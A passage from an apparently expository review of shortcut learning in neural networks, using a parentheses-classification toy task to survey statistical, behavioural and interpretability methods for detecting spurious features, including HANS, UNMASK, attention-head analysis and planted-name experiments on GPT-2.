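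Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose a feature is actually uninformative, but data collectors discard an example with probability r whenever the feature appears with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the fraction with the other label then tends to 1/(2 − r). Even a mild bias of r = 0.1 gives 0.526 instead of 0.5, and z reaches 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. Collecting more data in the same way makes the correlation easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

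They go further and argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. For example, a film review that contains "amazing" may be sarcastic. This argument does not apply to NESTED, where a closing parenthesis at the start is enough to make a string False. The first symbol is therefore informative in any dataset that contains both True strings and strings that start with a closing parenthesis. So a high z is a reason to test whether a model misuses a feature, and what counts as misuse depends on the intended rule.

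The test also flags far more features than any one model is likely to rely on. In the parentheses data, an opening parenthesis in second position has a z of about 60, and several later positions are informative too. A feature's z also doesn't measure how strongly it will affect a model. A name that appeared in 72 film reviews, all positive, would have a z of only 8.5, but in an experiment described below, names that rare changed many of a model's answers.

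Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up the correlations in natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first, the premise, makes the second, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They gave trained models single-word inputs and, for each label, compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when it read high-z words than low-z words. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in context.

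### Models that see only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained on inputs with an essential part missing. If it is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the remaining part must contain clues to the label. The best possible classifier that sees only the first symbol of each parenthesis string scores 75%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

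The method became well known in 2018, when two groups trained classifiers on NLI hypotheses without the premises. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without reading the premise, so these classifiers should have done no better than always guessing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67.0% on SNLI, where the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, they got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried ten datasets. Their classifier clearly beat the most common label on six, including SNLI at 69.0%, and did no better than that label on the other four.

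The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For contradictions they often used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", and for entailments they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added details or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the example in the SNLI instructions contains several of these patterns.

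Having a language model write the hypotheses does not solve the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on sentence pairs generated by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Fact-checking datasets have similar flaws. According to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), earlier work found that models given only the claim could be competitive with models also given the evidence.

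A strong baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model reading the whole input uses it. To test whether full models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop suggests this, but pairs without obvious clues may also be harder for other reasons.

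Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took examples that a weak model could solve from clues in the hypothesis or in individual words, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label while keeping the hypothesis the same. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, so it would get the new label wrong wherever it had got the old one right. RoBERTa, given both premise and hypothesis, averaged about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI pairs (own arithmetic). Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it fell to 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model clearly used the premise, though the old clues may still have influenced some of its answers.

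Low accuracy from a partial-input baseline does not rule out a shortcut either, because some shortcuts depend on the whole input. EQUAL-COUNT depends on every symbol in the string, so a classifier given only a few positions cannot reveal it.

### Controlled edits

Editing an input and checking whether the answer changes can show that a model uses a feature, provided that the edit changes nothing else that matters. Flipping the first parenthesis doesn't meet this condition. It turns `())(` into `)))(`, which no longer has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model that applies EQUAL-COUNT also changes its answer.

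Swapping two different symbols in a string doesn't change how many of each it contains. Swapping the first and third symbols of `())(` gives `))((`. EQUAL-COUNT is True for both strings and NESTED is False for both, so of the three rules only FIRST-SYMBOL gives a different answer. If a model's answer depends on the third symbol, it would also change, so the test should also swap the first symbol with symbols at other positions. For example, swapping the first two symbols of `())(` gives `)()(`, which has the same third symbol as the original.

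If a string has equal counts but is badly ordered, a swap that moves a closing parenthesis into first place, where an opening one was, preserves the correct answer, because a string that begins with a closing parenthesis cannot be nested. The reverse swap can change the correct answer. For example, exchanging the first two symbols of `)(()` produces `()()`, which is correctly nested.

The choice of starting strings matters even more. The networks in the FIRST-SYMBOL group reject strings with unequal counts regardless of their first symbol, so swaps in False training strings would not change the networks' answers.

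Larger datasets need edits that a program can make. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace one part of a two-part input with the same part of a random example. For example, a hypothesis paired with a random premise is almost always neutral. If a model predicted entailment or contradiction for the original pair and gives the same answer for the new one, it is probably ignoring the premise. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 new pairs by hand for each of ten datasets and found that the answer should change for 92% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset.

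They found that how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and that models did not always use a clue in the data. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3's test accuracy improved but its answers depended less on the replaced part, a drawback that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

This kind of replacement works well for detecting a model that ignores part of its input altogether, but less well for detecting FIRST-SYMBOL. Suppose a researcher keeps the opening parenthesis of a nested string and replaces everything after it with the corresponding part of a random training string. At length 20, only about 4% of such replacements would produce a badly ordered string with equal counts. A FIRST-SYMBOL network would answer correctly on the rest.

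Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, measured the effect of a planted shortcut by editing the test data. They inserted actors' names into 0.3% of film reviews, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Replacing the original names in positive test reviews with the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and using the "positive" actor's name in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. The effect grew with the number of planted names and weakened when a name sometimes appeared in reviews with the opposite label.

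Sets of edited examples can also contain correlations between single features and labels. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edits remove a single-feature correlation only if they change the correct label about half the time. In edited questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no question dataset, the median rate of label changes for individual words was 43%, and most of the original correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations looked much the same afterwards. A researcher who plans to train on edited examples should therefore run the z test on them as well.

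### Test sets on which candidate rules disagree

Another approach is to write down the rules that a model might have learned and collect inputs on which those rules give different answers. Li and colleagues' OOD strings are such inputs for EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED. The best-known example for natural language is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

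HANS tests three heuristics for NLI. The broadest is lexical overlap, which predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. It correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also predicts, wrongly, that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it. The other two are special cases, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time when it applies (own arithmetic).

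McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was one of the best at the time. All four were almost always right where the heuristics worked, but where the heuristics failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

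The breakdown is essential because a model that followed the heuristics perfectly would score 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other, averaging 50%, the same as a model that guessed. BERT's accuracy also varied among the overlap pairs on which the heuristic fails. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

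These scores describe models from 2019. Researchers still use HANS, but often on models that are far from the current frontier. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies it to a fine-tuned Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies it to BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Neither study shows how a 2026 frontier model would do. HANS has also been public for years, so a model trained on large parts of the web might score high partly because its training data included the test.

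Some newer datasets come with a check for the overlap shortcut. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that guesses the label from word overlap alone. The rule's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard version of the final dataset. The lower score means the shortcut is less useful, but it does not show whether a particular model follows it.

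The FIRST-SYMBOL networks also show that average accuracy is not enough to identify which rule a network uses. Their OOD accuracy is about 55%, and a rule that reads the last symbol instead would score the same, even though the two rules disagree on 52% of the OOD strings at ten pairs of parentheses. Splitting the strings by first symbol distinguishes the two rules, as the table shows.

| Rule, ten pairs | OOD accuracy | Accepts if first is `(` | Accepts if first is `)` |
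|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST-SYMBOL | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Last symbol is `)` | 55% | 42% | 47% |
| Rejects 55% of strings at random | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Equal counts, first `(` and last `)` | 81% | 42% | 0% |
| EQUAL-COUNT | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| NESTED | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues needed such a comparison of individual answers to rule out FIRST-SYMBOL in the deeper networks that passed through the 55% range during training. Even agreement with the rule on every string shows only how a network behaves on that test set, because the FIRST-SYMBOL networks must compute more than that rule to classify the ID strings.

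### Comparing many networks

Researchers can also train several networks that differ only in their random seeds and look for inputs on which they disagree. This requires neither labels for the new inputs nor a list of candidate rules. If networks with equally good ID accuracy give different answers to the same strings, the training data do not determine the answers for those strings.

Comparing networks' answers on the ID strings does little to reveal a shortcut, because two networks that are each 99% accurate on those strings can disagree on at most 2% of them. But on the OOD strings, a network that follows EQUAL-COUNT and one that follows FIRST-SYMBOL disagree more than half the time. Sorting the OOD strings by whether these two networks agree would quickly show that the first symbol explains the disagreement, because every disputed string begins with a closing parenthesis. The pattern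 is less clear among all 270 networks, and Li and colleagues found the FIRST-SYMBOL group by looking for clusters of similar answers.

A comparison can miss a behaviour if it includes too few networks. Ten networks picked at random from the whole population would miss FIRST-SYMBOL about half the time, although three picked from the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay would miss it only about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues trained their transformers and LSTMs in around 25 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, but training a large language model dozens of times would be far too expensive. Repeating only its fine-tuning might not be.

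Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because changing the seed does not expose a shortcut that the architecture and training procedure consistently favour. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed EQUAL-COUNT, so comparing them with one another would not show that they had learned the wrong rule if NESTED was the intended one.

### Which examples a network learns first

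A network that learns a shortcut early should make its early errors on examples that contradict the shortcut. Those errors can reveal hidden groups in the training data without anyone naming the feature that defines them. Ravuru and Srivastava describe earlier methods that infer groups from a model's errors. They also describe one that trains a second model to exaggerate the shortcut, then gives extra weight to the examples the second model gets wrong.

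In the ideal case, inspecting a network's errors would work well on the parentheses data. If the network answered only by the first symbol at some point in training, all its errors at that point would begin with an opening parenthesis, and someone reading through them would soon notice. The timing of the check matters because at most 2,000 errors would remain among the 200,000 training strings after the network reached 99% accuracy.

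Early errors have other causes too. A network that can count only roughly will tend to misclassify sequences with nearly equal counts, whatever the first symbol is. Mislabelled examples also produce lasting errors. A group of misclassified examples may therefore reflect difficulty or noise rather than a shortcut, and the method cannot show which without further checks.

There is some evidence that training behaviour is related to clues in the data. Gardner and colleagues repeated their z test on SNLI pairs that an earlier method, Dataset Cartography, had classed as "ambiguous" because a model's confidence in the right answer fluctuated during training. Far fewer words correlated significantly with the labels in these pairs than in a random sample of the same size. This result applies to the group as a whole and does not measure how often Dataset Cartography would sort an individual example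 correctly.

Finding the exceptions might not fix the networks that follow FIRST-SYMBOL on OOD strings, because these networks already classify the exceptions correctly. The strings that would expose their mistake are not in the training set, so no ordering of the training examples can reveal them.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of these methods require someone to suspect a feature before testing it. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to automate the search for suspect features in text. It first gives a language model small batches of training examples without their labels and prompts it to list surface patterns. For each pattern, the language model must write a one-line Python expression that is true or false for any input, so a program can check the whole dataset for that pattern.

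UNMASK then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, first on one part of the data and then on a separate part. It corrects for the number of tests and drops patterns that fail to replicate. The remaining patterns are available to the classifier as shortcuts. To test whether the trained classifier uses them, UNMASK looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often. If it does, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrites. A statistical test then measures whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

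On MultiNLI, the procedure found the familiar overlap and negation clues. It confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate features and RoBERTa six. RoBERTa did not use the features associated with contradiction that BERT relied on, although they were present in the data both models learned from. On a sentiment task, the procedure found associations in the data but did not confirm that the classifier used any of them, and retraining to remove those associations did not help.

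Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed features to form balanced groups and retrain the classifiers' last layer. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points, which is useful independent evidence because UNMASK had not started from a list of the heuristics that HANS tests. On a dataset of toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group was 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups.

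None of these figures is an error rate in the usual sense. Nine out of ten is the share of proposed features that were confirmed, and it leaves out any shortcuts that the language model failed to propose. The correction for multiple tests limits false associations in the data, but not mistakes in the edits. When several features occur in the same example, UNMASK normally removes them together and credits each one whose expression no longer applies. A harmless feature could therefore be credited with the effect of another that often occurs with it. Ravuru and Srivastava used a stricter version that removes one feature and keeps the others, but only on the toxic comments.

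The parentheses networks would be a hard case for UNMASK. A language model could easily propose `s[0]=="("`, which is very strongly associated with True. But the expression holds for every True string, and UNMASK has an optional filter that discards features that hold for nearly all examples of a label, treating them as part of the label's definition. Without the filter, the next step would compare a network's error rates on False strings that begin with each symbol. In a network with no training errors, both rates are zero and the feature fails the test. The test might still detect the feature in a network at 99% accuracy, since the error rate on False strings that begin with an opening parenthesis could be as high as 4%.

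Testing the opposite pattern, a closing parenthesis at the start as a sign of False, does not help either. The test needs examples that have the pattern but a different label, and no True string begins with a closing parenthesis. Running the same comparison on badly ordered strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses would expose the FIRST-SYMBOL networks immediately, but only if someone thought to include such strings.

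## Detecting shortcuts from inside the network

A network's answers on a test set with no badly ordered strings cannot show how it would classify such strings, but its internal activity on ordinary strings might. For each of their 270 transformers, Li and colleagues used attention on in-distribution strings to predict whether the network would follow NESTED, then checked the prediction against the network's answers on the OOD strings.

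### Heads that track violations

The networks compute their answer at the end-of-sequence token, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that token to each parenthesis. They call a parenthesis a violation token if the depth at that point is below zero. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation token more attention than any non-violation parenthesis, or if it gives every violation token less.

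In `())(((`, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so only the third parenthesis is a violation. A head tracks violations on this string if it gives the third parenthesis 30% of the attention and each of the others 10%, or if it gives the third 5% and each of the others 15%. A head that gives 20% to both the third and the fourth does not track them.

Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and non-violations. Properly nested strings have no violations, so only False strings can qualify for this test on in-distribution data. The test can therefore be run without any strings on which EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED disagree.

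Almost all the hierarchical heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations than to other parentheses. A sign-matching head does this only if the string ends below depth zero, and otherwise attends more to the other parentheses. On `())(((`, which ends at depth 2, a sign-matching head would attend least to the third parenthesis, which is the violation. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

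### How well the heads predict NESTED

Li and colleagues first tested the heads on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as following NESTED if it rejected more than half of the OOD strings. They found that 96% of the networks with a hierarchical head followed NESTED (precision), and 68% of the networks that followed NESTED had such a head (recall). A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a network follows NESTED, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

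The standard is lenient, though. A rule that checks only the counts and the two end symbols would meet it. FIRST-SYMBOL, which scored 55%, would also have met it if any of the deeper networks had followed that rule. High precision is also easier to achieve when the behaviour is common, and most two-layer networks leaned towards NESTED.

A second measure, AUROC, does not depend on how common the behaviour is. It is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen NESTED network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Here Li and colleagues counted a network as NESTED if it fell in the NESTED region of their map of OOD answers. They compared three predictors:

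| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the middle column, they repeatedly fitted the predictors on 150 networks drawn from all 270 and tested them on the other 120. Predictors based on a network's training settings did better than those based on its internals. The sample included one-layer networks, which had no hierarchical heads and never learned NESTED, so some comparisons were easy for every predictor.

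For the last column, they held out all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay. Only width varies among the settings within such a group, and it had no significant effect on the rule a network learned, so predictions from the settings were almost bound to fall to chance. The figure of 0.73 still shows that the heads can be used to distinguish between networks trained in the same way. That ability is more useful to someone who has a single finished network and no record of how similar ones behaved.

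General attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predicted OOD behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, even though they don't measure nesting. But a predictor that uses them must be trained on other networks whose OOD behaviour is already known, whereas hierarchical heads are defined from the rule itself.

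In the question-formation task, the corresponding head attends to the main-clause auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Li and colleagues counted a head only if it was in the first three of the six layers and put more than 20% of its attention on that auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of the 79 language models, 59 had such a head. The presence of such a head predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, and its AUROC on held-out models was 0.76.

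These figures are weaker than they look because they imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every model would already have a precision of 0.67. Among the 20 or so models without the head, about eight also followed the rule (own arithmetic).

### No detector for the first symbol

If NESTED is the intended rule, hierarchical heads can be used to detect it, but not to identify any particular shortcut. Li and colleagues offer no way to detect FIRST-SYMBOL from inside the network. All 90 one-layer networks lack hierarchical heads, so checking for them cannot distinguish the 18 networks that followed the first symbol from the 61 that accepted every OOD string.

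An obvious candidate is a head that attends strongly to the first position. Finding one would not be enough, because a network can use the first symbol a little and still follow EQUAL-COUNT. In the simple additive model described earlier,

score = b + a·s₁ − c·[counts differ],

the OOD answers depend on whether the first-symbol weight a exceeds the constant b. Ordinary strings could reveal both numbers (own derivation). `((()` and `)(((` have the same counts and differ in s₁, so their scores differ by 2a. A properly nested string such as `(())` has a score of a + b. If the three scores are −8, −12 and 2, then a is 2 and b is 0, and the network should follow FIRST-SYMBOL on badly ordered strings. If they are −9, −10 and 2, then a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, and it should follow EQUAL-COUNT.

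A trained network may not combine the two signals by simple addition, and other effects of order could disturb the comparison, so averaging over many pairs of strings would be better. Li and colleagues have released all 270 networks, which makes the idea easy to test.

### What happens when attention is flattened

A head can predict a behaviour without producing it, so Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads help to produce NESTED. They replaced every head's attention pattern with a uniform one, so that each position attended equally to itself and all earlier positions, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

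In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, while OOD accuracy changed substantially in many networks. The two changes had a correlation of just 0.24, so the change in a network's in-distribution accuracy poorly predicted the change in its OOD accuracy.

When Li and colleagues made attention uniform, networks with violation-detecting heads moved away from NESTED, as expected if those heads help apply the rule, but networks with sign-matching heads moved towards it. The presence of sign-matching heads, the most common hierarchical kind, therefore predicts that a network will follow the rule, even though the heads themselves work against it. The results were similar when the researchers flattened one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern instead of a uniform one.

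One possible reason is that every OOD string ends at depth zero. On such strings, a sign-matching head attends more to the parentheses that are not violations, and so less to the evidence that the string is badly ordered. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning NESTED or components that malfunction on unfamiliar data.

The opposite effects appeared only when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their attention on OOD strings. When they used attention on ordinary strings instead, flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. Someone with only ordinary strings could have used the heads to predict NESTED, but could not have found out which heads opposed it.

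This is a serious problem for causal tests that use only data like the training data, because such a test would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues propose that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. Another, simpler reason is that uniform attention is enough to compare the counts, and comparing the counts is enough to classify every training string. Removing a mechanism that checks the order therefore need not cause any errors on those strings.

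The same reasoning applies to ablating the first-symbol term in the additive model, which changes OOD answers but no training label. An ablation that doesn't affect in-distribution accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

The language models did not show the same reversal. Flattening the heads that attend to the main-clause auxiliary changed average out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models kept perfect in-distribution accuracy. Those heads predicted the rule but had no measurable effect on its use.

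### Planted names and the heads that read them

Causal tests have done better when researchers already knew the shortcut and had inputs on which it changed the answer. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews and traced the effect of a "negative" actor through GPT-2. They ran the model on 200 positive reviews containing the actor's name, then again with the name replaced by a random one of the same length and gender. They then patched activity from the random-name run into the run with the actor's name, one component at a time, and measured how much the scores for the two labels changed.

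A few attention heads in the last layers had by far the largest direct effect. Eshuijs and colleagues call them label heads because their output directly favours one label. The strongest of them attended more to the actor's name than to random names. Further patching showed that the label heads got their information mainly from the feed-forward networks, especially the one in the first layer. It is likely that the first-layer network adds features associated with the actor's name and that the label heads carry them to the final position, where the model predicts the label.

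They then tested how much of the shortcut this route explains by copying only the route's activity into reviews with random names. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 percentage points, compared with 19.5 when the reviews contained the actor's name, so the route reproduced 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the name favours the correct label, it reproduced 69%. The rest of the effect must reach the answer in other ways.

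Disabling the label heads removed most of the shortcut's influence. The table gives one network's accuracy on its test reviews. The figures in the "Before" column follow from the changes Eshuijs and colleagues report.

| Reviews | Name in the review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | "Negative" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
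| Negative | "Positive" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, with almost no drop in accuracy on the original reviews. Nearly all of the remaining loss was in the negative reviews, where it was still about 11 points.

The shortcut was easiest to locate when planted names were common in the training data. When they were rarer, more components took part in the shortcut, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished a planted name from a random one. The shortcut also did less harm in those networks. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names in film reviews and note that other heads can sometimes compensate for disabled ones.

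### Attribution methods on planted shortcuts

Input attribution is a more common way to look for shortcuts in text. It scores each word by its importance to the model's answer, and the scores are usually shown as highlighting. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether the highlights can be trusted. They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew which words should be highlighted.

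They used three datasets, two of film reviews and one of possibly toxic comments, and added artificial tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single token. In another, the token counted only if a certain other token was also present. In the third, two tokens were always present and their order determined the label. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

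Before testing any attribution method, Bastings and colleagues checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. Models trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7% on new examples with the planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then measured what share of the planted tokens appeared at the top of each method's ranking, counting only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others.

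The table compares three methods. The gradient method uses the length of the output's gradient with respect to a word's vector, which measures how much the output would respond to a small change in that vector. Gradient times input multiplies the same gradient by the vector. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. Each cell gives the range over the three datasets, where 1 is a perfect score.

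| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

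No method was best for both models. Gradient length worked very well for BERT, but when the shortcut used two tokens, it typically found about half of the planted tokens in the LSTM. Gradient times input found every shortcut that used one token in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. A method that passes a test on one model, or on a very simple shortcut, can therefore fail on another model or a more complex shortcut. All the results come from a single run of each model, so small differences between results mean little.

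Eshuijs and colleagues built another attribution method from their label heads. It scores each word by multiplying a head's attention to the word by how much the word's vector, passed through that head, would favour one label. This takes one run of the model, while LIME takes many. Both methods separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The head-based scores also left a wider gap between the two sets of names, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off.

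Highlighting individual words is less suited to a rule like FIRST-SYMBOL. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts made of particular words because they doubted that people could recognise even a simple positional rule from a dozen highlighted examples. They also point out that highlights do not show how a model combines the words.

Changing one symbol at a time can miss the role of the first symbol in a network that computes "equal counts and first symbol `(`" (own derivation). The network accepts `())(`, and changing any one symbol makes the counts unequal, so the output becomes False. It rejects `)()(`, and the output stays False after any single change. A method that recorded these outputs would rate all four symbols as equally important in `())(` and equally unimportant in `)()(`, although the first symbol explains why the network treats the two strings differently.

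### Patterns that mislead

Even a clear attention pattern may have little to do with how a network solves its task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that generate nested brackets of several types, rather than classify finished strings. They prove that a two-layer transformer can do this at any length with uniform attention. Someone searching such a network for a head that points to the most recent unmatched bracket would find none, even though the network performs the task perfectly.

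Training does not reliably produce the readable pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on the same string. The average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Yet all the networks predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time. This variation could plausibly explain why checking for hierarchical heads missed about a third of the networks that followed NESTED, as Li and colleagues also suggest.

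Wen and colleagues object to methods that examine a single component of a network, but they do not conclude that its internals are useless. They used their theory to derive a measure of how well the effects of matching brackets cancel out, since a completed pair should not affect what comes later. Among networks with a restricted first layer, those with better cancellation did better on strings around 16 times as long as the training strings. A training penalty that improved cancellation also improved accuracy on the long strings. The measure may have worked because a correct solution needs this cancellation but does not need a readable attention pattern.

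A related risk is that a network simplified to make it easier to understand may behave differently from the original on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tests this on two-layer transformers trained to predict nested brackets. When the vectors that determine attention were reduced to four dimensions, nearly all the predictions stayed the same on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original networks were still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often gave different answers. Sending all the attention to the single highest-scoring position instead made the simplified networks slightly better than the originals on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

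The same study also tested networks trained to complete Java code. After a similar simplification of one head that helps copy names from earlier in the code, the network kept its original prediction in 75% of the relevant cases in Java, but in as few as 61% in other programming languages. These figures count only cases that the original network got right.

Replacing the first-symbol term in the additive model with a constant would hide FIRST-SYMBOL in the same way, and anyone relying on the simplified model would predict the wrong rule.

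Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They cite 2024 and 2025 research that found that the features depend heavily on the data used to find them, and that a feature that controls behaviour on one distribution may not control it on another.

### Checking a known mechanism on new inputs

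The best evidence that causal analysis can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs comes from a larger model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, would answer individual questions correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model had to determine whether an item's price lay between two limits.

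Their most successful method starts from an internal variable that the model is known to use when it answers correctly, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. For a new question, they take the part of the model's activity that represents this variable and insert it into runs on other questions that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as the variable's value implies they should, the model has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts a correct answer to the new question.

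They tested this after changing details that should not matter, for example by adding typos or rephrasing the question. The method was the best predictor in eight of ten such tests and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

The price task shows why causal information helps. On ordinary questions, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained here on the model's internal activity at the last position of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.955, better than the causal method's 0.907. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while the causal method's fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned signals that correlated with correct answers on the ordinary questions but not on the reformatted ones.

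This is compatible with the ablation results of Li and colleagues, who show that the effect of removing a mechanism on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its role on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues instead examine the model while it processes the new input, so they can see whether a mechanism still works there. They also found that some representations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

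Researchers must identify a mechanism before they can use the method, which predicts whether a particular answer is correct but does not show which rule the model has learned. Its results were less convincing on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the known mechanism was very incomplete.

The method might also fail on a shortcut like FIRST-SYMBOL. Huang and colleagues assume that a model will probably be right again if it keeps using the mechanism behind its correct answers. A network that computes "equal counts and first symbol `(`" uses the same mechanism on `(())`, which it classifies correctly, and on the OOD string `())(`, which it gets wrong if NESTED is the intended rule. The mechanism doesn't break down on the OOD string, so a test that looks for a breakdown would predict a correct answer.
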